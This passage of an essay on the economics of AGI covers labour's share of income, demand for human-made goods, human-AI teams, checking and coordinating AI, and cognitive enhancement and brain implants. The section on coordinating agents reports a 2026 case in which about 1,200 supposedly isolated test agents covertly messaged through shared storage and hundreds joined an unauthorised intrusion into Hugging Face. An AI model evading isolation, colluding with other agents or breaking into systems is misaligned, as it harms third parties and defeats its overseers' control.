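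The preference is much less reliable when people have to pay. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half believed that the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and the other half knew that ChatGPT had. Readers who knew rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. But when asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, both groups offered an average of about 18 cents, with a difference of only 0.2 cents. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing did not offer more for it. The experiment may understate the preference, because participants were already halfway through the story and nobody else could see what they paid.

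*Creative destruction* (2026) reports a similar result from an experimental market for games. Consumers would pay more for games designed by AI than for games designed by humans. Knowing who had designed each game didn't significantly change this difference, nor did knowing that the human designer would receive their money. Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker reported "consumer indifference between human and AI production" in a 2025 laboratory study of artworks. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a larger follow-up with about 1,000 bidders, nevertheless predicts lower bids for prints and poetry mugs labelled as AI-made.

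Music falls somewhere in between. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found that listeners liked AI-generated songs more than human ones, but were less willing to pay for them or hear them again after learning that AI had made them. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop, and an earlier experiment with electronic dance music found no drop. Perhaps pop fans care more about a particular singer than dancers do, who mainly want a good track.

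Sales figures from one online market look better for human sellers. Fortune (2026) reports that AI generated one in six of the 3D models uploaded to the marketplace CGTrader, but these earned only $1 of every $90 in revenue. The customers are largely professionals, such as architects and game designers, who need components that work. They may have found the AI-generated models worse, in which case the gap will close as AI improves.

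Almost all of this evidence concerns objects and recordings, whose buyers never meet the maker. Imas's argument depends more on nurses, teachers and therapists. He told Patel that a doctor could keep a relational job even if AI did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* gives some reason to doubt this, since people valued artworks less even when AI had only assisted a human artist, though patients may feel differently about medicine. Imas agrees that the data are missing, and wants researchers to ask people what they would pay for a fully automated service and for the same service with a person doing one of the tasks.

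### Where else the money could go

Trammell sets out the case that labour's share will stay high, then argues against it. He expects the taste for human-provided goods to slow the fall in labour's share but not stop it.

His simplest objection is that other things will also stay scarce. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals, clear flight paths for private jets and patented products could all absorb the money that people save on cheap goods. Mining alone accounts for 1.2% of US GDP, compared with 1.1% for arts, entertainment and recreation combined, and wages in those industries come to less than 0.6%. We can't predict from scarcity alone which of these small shares will grow.

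Contests can absorb any amount of machinery. If two companies in a lawsuit both double their legal budgets, neither gains an advantage, and each still has just as much reason to outspend the other. The same applies to armies, advertising and cybersecurity. If the larger army nearly always wins, doubling both armies doesn't make an extra robot soldier any less valuable, and military spending could grow until it dominates the economy. But some contests reach a limit. Once both sides have excellent AI lawyers, the facts may decide the case, and further spending would be wasted.

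Some wants may have no limit either. A philanthropist who believes that every additional happy mind makes the world better could keep paying for computers to run more of them. Others might keep spending to live longer. Most people may not have such tastes, but Trammell points out that a single person who did, and who accumulated enough capital, could in principle push labour's share towards zero. He makes a related point about status, which people can compete for by hiring the most servants or by owning the most companies. Those who prefer companies will accumulate more wealth, so their preferences will increasingly shape what the economy produces. This weakens Imas's argument from rivalry, because people can satisfy a desire to be ahead of others without buying anything human-made.

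Time may be a bigger obstacle for human company than money. Trammell changes the formula to

$$u = (1-L)\,N(1-e^{-K}) + L,$$

where $L$ is now the fraction of a person's time that goes to human-provided experiences and $N$ is the quality of the machine-made alternative. When machine-made goods are plentiful, a full day of them is worth $N$ and a full day of human-provided experiences is worth 1. If $N$ is 2, the consumer spends no time at all on human performers, even if they perform for nothing. People who prefer a driverless taxi would likewise not want a human driver for free. Appetite works the same way, since a meal cooked by a person takes the place of one that might be healthier and taste better.

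The conclusion depends on $N$ exceeding 1, so it assumes that machines can more than make up for the missing human. That seems likely for taxis but much less certain for a friend, a teacher or a priest. Machines can also improve human-provided experiences, as better sound equipment improves concerts. Trammell accepts this but expects robot performances to improve by at least as much.

### New inventions and the Mongolian singer

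Trammell's most persuasive objection is that inventors keep creating new things for people to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. People did become far richer, but singers' share of spending is still close to zero because inventions like cars and smartphones gave people other things to spend on. In terms of the first formula, these inventions raised the ceiling of 10. A superintelligence could presumably raise it much faster.

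He finds the same pattern in soft drinks. Coca-Cola's original drink had over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than 20% now. Nobody made a perfect copy of it, but rivals introduced enough other drinks to take most of the growth. Joachim Hubmer's study of US spending suggests the same pattern across the whole economy. Richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce, as Imas says, but labour's share fell as the country grew richer. Trammell thinks it fell because new uses for machines outweighed the shift in tastes.

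Imas replies that craft work declined while most families were still too poor to turn down a cheaper shirt or chair. Once such things cost almost nothing, he expects people to return to human makers, and he points to billionaires who already buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that the rich have bought more human-made goods than the poor since the Dark Ages. Average incomes have since grown hundreds of times over, but the predicted shift towards performers hasn't happened. Billionaires can only buy goods that exist today, so their spending is a poor guide to what people will buy after decades of AI-led invention.

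The two economists disagree less than they seem to in this exchange. Imas accepts that labour's share could fall, and claims only that it would stay substantial in rich countries. Trammell is asking about the very long run, and he concedes that people may never prefer a machine to Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Historical evidence supports Trammell's view of the direction of the labour share, but it doesn't rule out a small share that lasts. Until now, workers have also been protected by machines' inability to do most of their work, and AGI would remove that protection.

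### Which jobs would last, and who would earn the income

Lists of jobs that would survive AGI often mix work that customers want a person to do with work that machines can't yet do cheaply. The distinction matters because jobs of the second kind are protected only until machines can do them cheaply.

| Why the job might last | Examples | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want a person | Nannies, clergy, singers, sports coaches | A change in taste, or a better use of the customer's time |
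| Law or public trust reserves the decision for a person | Judges, legislators, military commanders | A change in the law, or growing trust in AI |
| Somebody has to explain to AI systems what people want | Project managers, software designers | Clients who talk to the AI directly |
| A robot costs more than the worker | Plumbers, furniture restorers, firefighters | Cheaper robots |

Only the jobs in the first two rows could survive once machines are capable and cheap. Imas notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But most of those people have jobs because no machine can do the work, so the figure doesn't show how many customers would insist on a person if a machine could do it.

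The income could also go to very few people. A singer can sell the same recording to a billion listeners, and most of them will choose from a small number of stars. Trammell warns that top entertainers alone might keep the labour share up while everyone else's wages shrink as a fraction of GDP. Imas answers that nobody needs to be Picasso to be a good teacher or carer. Care work supports his point, because each carer can look after only a few people at a time, so even the best leave room for millions of others. People can also enjoy the company of friends and family without paying for it, and they would have more time for one another if they worked fewer hours.

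Carers and tutors would also need customers with money. In Trammell's example, people well below the average income buy no human services, so if a few families owned most of the machines, everyone else would compete to serve those families. Imas worries more about developing countries, whose economies depend on making standard goods for rich countries and whose citizens may be unable to afford many human services from each other.

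### Would AI systems hire people?

Patel argues that even if everyone preferred a human barista, money would flow out of the human economy and little would come back. People would spend part of their income on each other and part on machine-made goods, but the machines that build factories and do research would have no reason to buy coffee from a person.

If humans control 10% of all spending and devote 60% of it to human services, and people have no other paid work, labour's share of income is 6%. It is that low even though people spend most of their money on human services. The share is also 6% if humans own every machine but reinvest 90% of their income in more machines and spend 60% of the rest on human services.

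The tastes of AI systems would matter only if the systems came to control their own spending. Developers could try to give them a taste for human music or conversation, but a system that spent much of its income on human performers would have less to reinvest and would grow more slowly than rivals that spent nothing on them.

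## Do people working with AI add something that AI alone does not?

Some customers will pay for a singer or nanny because she is human. An employer who cares only about results needs another reason to keep paying people once AI can do their jobs, and one possibility is that a person with AI tools does better work than AI alone. AI tools are the first widespread form of augmentation, which means raising what a person can do. Brain implants and genetic enhancement would be later forms.

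A firm gains by adding a person to an AI system only if

$$V_{\text{pair}} - V_{\text{AI}} > c,$$

where $V$ is the value of an hour's work and $c$ is what the person costs, including wages and any delay. If AI alone produces work worth $1,000 an hour and the pair produces $1,030, the person can earn at most $30 an hour. Most studies of AI at work instead compare people who have AI tools with people who don't. That comparison measures how much the tools help people, but not how much people help the AI.

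### Human-computer chess teams

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both sides could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month before. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, and Kasparov credited their skill at managing the machines.

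That skill lost its value as chess programs improved. In 2017, a program playing without human help won the Ultimate Challenge, a tournament on the Infinity Chess site, ahead of the human-computer teams. Nobody can date the change exactly, because most top-level games end in draws, which would hide a small human contribution. Chess has fixed rules and clear results, so it suits machines better than most jobs do.

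### Experiments that tested people, AI and both together

The broadest evidence from other kinds of work is now a few years old. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

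The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments that used the same design for each task, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%, so an employer would have got more accurate results from the AI alone, even if the people had worked for free.

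People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. Showing people the AI's confidence or explanations made no significant difference. Pairs did better on tasks that involved creating something, beating the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.19, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance.

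The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's, so the averages are out of date. The split between tasks where adding a person helps and tasks where it makes the result worse probably matters more. If it still holds, each task at which AI overtakes people moves from the first group to the second.

The harm isn't inevitable, because the person doesn't have to have the last word. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), pairs reliably beat both members when researchers combine their independent judgements statistically. Suppose that a person and an AI system each estimate a quantity without bias, and that their errors are unrelated. If the errors have variances $v_H$ and $v_A$, the best weighted average of the two estimates has variance

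$$\frac{v_A v_H}{v_A + v_H},$$

which is always smaller than $v_A$. Even a poor judge therefore adds something. But if the person's variance is nine times the AI's, the improvement is 10%, and if it is 99 times the AI's, the improvement is 1%. The person's wage doesn't shrink in the same way, so at some point the contribution stops covering the cost.

### Recent studies in medicine and software

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) tested 92 doctors on written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some with only conventional references, and also tested GPT-4 alone. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than the other doctors, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone. Three prominent studies from 2026 each leave out part of this comparison.

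A Swedish mammography trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026), followed about 106,000 women and compared radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload (ecancer, 2026). This is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists, but the trial had no group whose scans AI read alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

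Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system solved 83% of very hard simulated cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. No doctor worked with the system. Given such a wide gap, the older experiments suggest that a doctor with the final say would lower its score. But simulated patients don't need anyone to examine them or persuade them to accept treatment.

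Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared programmers who had AI with programmers who didn't, and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) offers a likely explanation in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can take responsibility for, and he estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work even before AI.

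If that third becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a project takes 79% as long as before and output rises by about 27%. This is close to the measured 30%, but the match may be partly luck because the calculation uses 180%, the top of the range. The arithmetic explains why programmers still have plenty to do, but we can't infer from it whether AI could take over the other two-thirds.

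### Checking AI's work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that people will be most valuable for checking AI's work. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls with the price of compute, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly. Machines can safely take over work that is cheap to automate and cheap to check. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check is dangerous, because firms will be tempted to use the results unchecked. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect this dangerous kind of work to grow as AI agents take on longer tasks.

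A scarce skill isn't necessarily a well-paid one, however. A firm gains from a check only if

$$p\,q\,D > c_H,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the AI has made a mistake, $q$ is the chance that the checker catches it, $D$ is the damage it would do and $c_H$ is the cost of the check. Suppose that a mistake in a contract costs $50,000, that the AI makes one in 2% of contracts, and that a lawyer who charges $200 catches 80% of them. The check saves $800 on average and is well worth buying. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%, the check saves only $80. If the error rate stays at 2% but the contracts become so intricate that the lawyer catches just one mistake in ten, it saves $100. Demand for human checkers can therefore disappear either because AI becomes reliable or because people can no longer follow its work, and superintelligence could do both.

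Neither has happened yet. Narayanan and his team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes behaving consistently and recognising one's own failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points. He hopes it will keep improving. People are therefore needed to check AI's work largely because models are still unreliable, which better models could change.

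Catalini and colleagues themselves doubt that the role is stable. Junior staff learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work, so if AI does that work, fewer people will become expert enough to check it. Experts also produce training data for their replacements whenever they write down what they know. They also warn that if AI checks AI, both systems may miss the same errors. That objection is weaker for work that can be checked mechanically. For example, software can already check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and it doesn't share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the proof.

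They also see a role for people in underwriting AI's work, which means accepting liability if it goes wrong. The underwriter has to be able to pay damages, so the role depends more on law and wealth than on skill. An insurance company could do it with few employees, and the income would then go mainly to its owners.

### Coordinating AI agents

Alex Imas, who expects spending to shift towards human services, has also studied the prospects of managers. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence at tasks from coordination, the ability to work well with others. Competence makes a firm more productive at any size, while coordination determines how large it can grow before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the benefits of dividing up the work. In their worked example, the most productive number of workers is

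$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-y} - 1,$$

where $y$ is the firm's average coordination score. At 0.75 the best size is 6, and at 0.97 it is about 57. At 1 or above there is no limit, and a larger firm always produces more per worker.

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are bad at both coding and writing but score 0.97 for coordination, while everyone else scores 0.75. Pay is measured as a multiple of the cost of running one copy of an AI system. The table shows what people earn as AI improves.

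| | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI beats everyone at coding and writing but is no better at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the last row, coordinators earn more than specialists because each one makes a team of very capable AI copies more productive, but they still earn 80% less than before AI. Once AI's own coordination score passes 1, one giant AI firm takes over the larger of the example's two markets, and coordinators start to lose their jobs. If AI is also better than everyone at coding and writing, no coordinator has a job. The specialists still find work in a small niche market, but only because they will accept very low pay. Imas and colleagues do not extend that result to AI that keeps improving.

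Current AI agents coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information when handing over work or failed to check results. In other experiments, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. *rTaste* (2026), a test of how well AI agents choose research experiments, finds that a team of agents proposes no better experiments on average than one agent alone.

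A case from July 2026 is harder to interpret. During cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents discovered a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown of coordination, since the agents were not doing their assigned tasks, but it also suggests that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without a human manager. Firms may need people to control such groups well after they stop needing people for productivity.

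People have no obvious lasting advantage here. Copies of one model have the same training and can hand over their complete working notes, whereas human colleagues have to summarise what they know and may have their own careers to protect. The gap could therefore close, although nobody knows when. Imas expects AI's economic effects to appear in wages before employment, as they do in the second row of the table.

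### Choosing goals and judging ideas

Narayanan thinks people will increasingly direct work while machines carry it out. He compares this to the shift from rowing boats to ships, whose crews navigate instead of pulling oars. He argues that AI improves fastest at tasks with a checkable answer, so human effort will move to deciding what is worth doing and evaluating the results. He also claims that tools and learning limit human performance far more than biology does. If so, better AI would make people more capable too, and people with AI could stay ahead of AI acting alone.

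People working with AI can do worse than the AI alone because they overrule it at the wrong times, as the hotel-review experiment shows. They could match the AI by always accepting its answer, but someone who does that adds nothing worth a wage. Narayanan's claim therefore depends on people continuing to have better judgement than AI about at least some things.

Research is a good place to look for such an advantage. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs where experienced researchers had a clear preference. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Newer models scored near or below chance in a rerun by Sarah Wang (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. But researchers' preferences define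 the right answers in this test, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also be marked wrong when it disagreed with them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a measure that depends less on individual opinions. AI agents read a field's literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which were compared with the papers the field published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of the papers. The agents were better at finding the directions that researchers would pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches. This is some evidence against the idea that people will choose the direction while AI carries out the work.

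Models can also become better at solving problems without becoming better at understanding what somebody wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a model OpenAI released in November 2026 solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user meant it to do. This is his impression as a reviewer rather than a measurement.

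AI companies still leave the largest decisions to people. *rTaste* cites an assessment by the research group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. The companies may think their agents lack judgement, or they may want to stay in charge. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) defends joint research by people and AI partly on safety grounds. A company concerned about safety might keep people in its research teams even if they slowed the work.

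In one sense, AI also can't outdo people at choosing goals. A customer needs no skill to want a larger kitchen, and no machine can be better at having her wishes. This advantage would last, but she can't earn a living from it, and she needs her own money to get the kitchen built. The designer who turns her wishes into a plan is paid for his work, but he would lose that job if AI learned to ask her the right questions.

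### When the law requires a person

A legal requirement for human involvement could protect workers even if they added nothing to the quality of the work. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) shows how much it might be worth. In its model, people earn wages while compute is scarce because their work saves compute, much as in Restrepo's model. If compute is plentiful and AI can attempt problems without any human act, everyone who has less knowledge than the AI loses their job. But if every problem still requires a human act, plentiful compute makes human time the bottleneck, and workers receive all the income. Their wages also become more equal, because expertise adds less when everybody has a very capable assistant.

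Garicano gives radiology as an example. AI beat radiologists on some tests by 2017, yet he reports record demand and pay for them, which he attributes to liability and the variety of real cases. Better models could learn to handle unusual scans, but liability will keep a person involved until lawmakers or courts change the rules. Even while those rules last, they might not protect many jobs. Swedish radiologists in the mammography trial stayed responsible for the scans while doing 44% less reading, and a law that required only a signature would let one doctor approve far more scans.

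He also argues that full displacement requires a shortage of problems for AI to work on. Turning a messy need into a well-defined task costs money, but firms will keep doing it as long as the AI's solution is worth more than that cost. New tasks keep compute scarce, which keeps wages above zero, though not necessarily high enough to live on.

### How quickly would firms and institutions change?

Narayanan expects all this to take decades. He thinks the main obstacles to using AI lie outside the laboratory and include connecting it to existing systems, giving it access to knowledge that professionals have never written down, and rewriting regulations. Medical treatments need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, no matter how capable their inventor is. He concludes that no laboratory breakthrough could suddenly put everyone out of work, though his overall framework applies only if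 there is no discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

His evidence is that automation has often created work. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. The number of radiologists has grown, and employment among translators has stayed roughly stable even though AI nearly matched them almost a decade ago. These cases show that a job doesn't immediately disappear when one of its tasks can be automated. They are weaker evidence about the long run, because in each case people kept the parts of the work that machines couldn't do. Teller employment in the United States has since fallen as customers moved to online banking.

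New firms could also adopt AI faster than old ones. In a variant of the example from *Organizing Intelligence*, people won't work for less than it costs to run one AI copy. All twelve specialists keep their jobs as AI gets better at coordinating, until firms staffed entirely by AI can undercut the human ones. Then they all lose their jobs at once. This can happen without any existing firm reorganising, because customers leave for the new firms. The new firms would still need licences, land and buyers who trusted them, so the change would be slower in medicine than in software.

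Narayanan wants governments to prevent this outcome. He argues that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be a catastrophe for dignity and democracy, even if the AI behaved well. But Christian Catalini, according to MIT Sloan, expects competitive pressure to defeat attempts to confine AI to assisting people. A country that banned AI-run firms would also have to keep out cheaper products from AI-run firms abroad, or its own companies would lose their customers to those firms.

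## Could enhancing the human brain keep people competitive?

AI tools add to what people can do without changing their brains. Drugs, genetic selection, brain implants and perhaps one day software copies of human minds could change the brain itself. If the improvement were large enough, people might keep competing with machines for ordinary work. The improvement would have to continue, because machines keep getting better. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year.

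### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate (Ritalin) help people stay alert and concentrate by changing the levels of the chemicals that brain cells use as signals. The benefit is small in healthy adults. Roberts and colleagues pooled the available trials in 2020 and found that methylphenidate improved cognitive test scores by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while dextroamphetamine made no clear difference. On an IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about three points, and the effect ends when the drug wears off.

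These drugs may help even less with difficult work. In a 2023 study, Bowman and colleagues gave them to volunteers and asked the volunteers to fill a knapsack of limited size with the most valuable combination of items. People on the drugs spent longer and made more moves, but their knapsacks were worth slightly less.

Results for electrical stimulation, which passes a weak current through the scalp, are mixed. In a 2015 review, Horvath and colleagues found no reliable benefit from single sessions in healthy people. Grover and colleagues reported in 2022 that one session a day for four days improved word recall in people over 65 for at least a month. That result is more promising for people whose memory is declining with age than for those whose memory is already strong.

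Small gains can still add up if enough people share them. A passage quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical safe, cheap drug that raises cognitive performance by 1%. If the world's 10 million scientists all took it, the effect would be like hiring another 100,000. That would be a bargain today, but once AI can do research, a company could add as many AI researchers by renting more compute, and do so again the following year.

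### Choosing embryos by their genes

Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain in IQ points is

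$$\text{gain} = i_n \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}.$$

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and $R^2$ is the fraction of the variance in IQ that the score explains among unrelated people. The formula halves $R^2$ because siblings share many of their genes, which leaves only about half of the population's genetic variance within a family. The factor $i_n$ is how many standard deviations above the average the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies. For ten draws, it is 1.54. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance, the gain is $1.54 \times 15 \times 0.224$, or about five points.

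| Embryos | Score explains 10% of variance | 16% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 8.4 points | 10.6 | 15.3 |

Choosing from 100 embryos instead of 10 increases the gain by only about 60%. Tripling the accuracy of the score increases it by slightly more than that.

Kirkegaard reports in *A new polygenic score for intelligence* that the company Herasight says its score explains 16% of the variance in cognitive ability in UK Biobank, a large British health database. The formula converts that into a gain of 6.5 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. A commenter at Aporia Magazine reports that Herasight's own calculator gives about 7, assuming the chosen embryo implants successfully. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, puts the maximum gain from scores based on common genetic variants at about 9 points.

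Critics arrive at similar numbers. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates a gain of 6 IQ points, or about ten months of extra schooling, from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos. It presents this as an upper limit because the published scores it discusses were much less accurate than the one it assumes. The two sides disagree less about the arithmetic than about how well the scores work in practice and whether 6 points would matter.

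A score can also overstate how well it predicts differences between siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly picked up genes that are common in well-off families, which are useless for choosing between siblings. Developers therefore need to check whether the sibling with the higher score does better. Kirkegaard writes that Herasight's score also improves on earlier ones within families. Companies sell similar tests for disease risk. Researchers quoted in USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* modelled a choice among ten embryos and found that in most cases the reduction in disease risk was very small and highly uncertain.

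Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos, so the typical gain would be smaller still. It would also arrive late, since a child conceived in 2026 will probably start work in the late 2040s. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

Larger gains would need technology that doesn't exist yet. In iterated embryo selection, laboratories would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, use them to make new embryos, and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Five rounds at 5.2 points each would add at most 26 points, and probably less, because selection would use up the useful variation. The article *Iterated embryo selection* reports that forecasters on the site Metaculus once expected the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem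 cells around 2033. It also cites surveys in which only 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, although IVF was similarly unpopular before the first IVF baby in 1978.

Gene editing could in principle raise intelligence more than embryo selection can. But each genetic variant has such a small effect that an editor would have to change many at once without damaging anything else. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says this "may be quite a few years away". He prioritizes making eggs in the laboratory, because the number of embryos limits what selection can achieve.

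### Brain-computer interfaces in 2026

Implants can work in adults, so they avoid the twenty-year wait. A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain, and software translates it into text or commands. Progress has been fast for people with paralysis. Stanford Medicine (2023) reported that Pat Bennett, who could no longer speak intelligibly, used an interface to produce 62 words a minute by trying to talk, more than three times the previous record.

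The best evidence of everyday usefulness comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), a study of a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. When he tries to speak, 256 electrodes record from the part of his brain that controls speech. A neural network estimates the intended speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, and a language model works out the most likely words. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. In tests, the software got more than 99% of words right at 31 words a minute and 96.5% at 50.

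Another team's typing implant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that a system decoded about 80 Chinese characters a minute with over 95% accuracy, or 110 with over 90% when the user mouthed the words silently. Only one patient has tried that system.

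These devices can save a career, as the man with ALS shows. But they give a healthy worker no advantage, because people normally talk at about 160 words a minute, according to Freethink's *New brain implant breaks record for turning thoughts into text*.

Companies are still testing implants on patients. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, announced in late November 2026 that US regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, a large study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the trial is for people with ALS and that Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants. Paradromics, a Texas rival, announced in September that its first participant could speak in real time through a fully implanted device.

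Merge Labs, which the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, has more ambitious aims but fewer results. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that it raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. It plans to use ultrasound instead of electrodes, with engineered proteins that would make the activity of brain cells visible at a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre. BCI Intel's *Merge Ultrasound BCI* lists the project as preclinical, with no published human data. Meta is also working on a method without surgery, which it described in *From Brain Waves to Words* in June 2026.

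Surgery is a serious obstacle to giving healthy people brain implants. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews evidence from small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients, with incomplete long-term follow-up, and warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe. Someone who can't speak may reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy accountant who wants to work faster probably shouldn't.

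### Would a faster connection make anyone think faster?

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that implants were unlikely to make healthy people much cleverer. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and much of the brain is used to interpret them. More data would not speed up thinking unless the rest of the brain could also process it faster. Upgrading nearly all of the brain would amount to building AGI, and there would be no reason to put an AGI inside a person's skull. Anyone can already get most of the benefits of a computer by looking at a screen.

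Later research gives more precise numbers for his argument. Zheng and Meister surveyed typing, memory, perception and other tasks, and found that people make choices that affect the result at only about 10 bits a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) notes. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the man with ALS was communicating at about 5 bits a second, and ordinary speech is about 13.

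In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) explains why additional electrodes may not raise this rate much. They give the software a clearer signal, which reduces errors, and they might let it predict a word before the user has finished forming it. But the user still has to decide what to say next and confirm that the software got it right. The brain also contains many half-formed words and impulses that the user would never choose to express, so reading more of them gives the user more to check. Jiang also doubts that implants could upload physical skills, because one pianist's brain activity would be of little use to another with different hands and reflexes.

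There are good objections to the 10-bit figure. In a comment summarized in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski reply that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. Paradromics makes a similar case, and adds that 10 bits a second may not capture the full range of human experience. *Living Together* (2017) estimates that the human brain computes about $10^{16}$ times as much as it can communicate, while for a computer the ratio is about 10. If much of that hidden activity consists of finished ideas, a better connection could transmit them. Jiang regards how much hidden activity of this kind there is as an open question.

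For most office work, though, employers pay for deliberate thinking. Even a perfect connection between brain and computer would add little if thinking stayed at its present speed. An engineer who spends a fifth of her day typing, reading and clicking would get that time back, raising her output by 25%. Faster control of movement could help someone who operates a robot remotely, but only until robots can control themselves well enough.

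### Merging with AI

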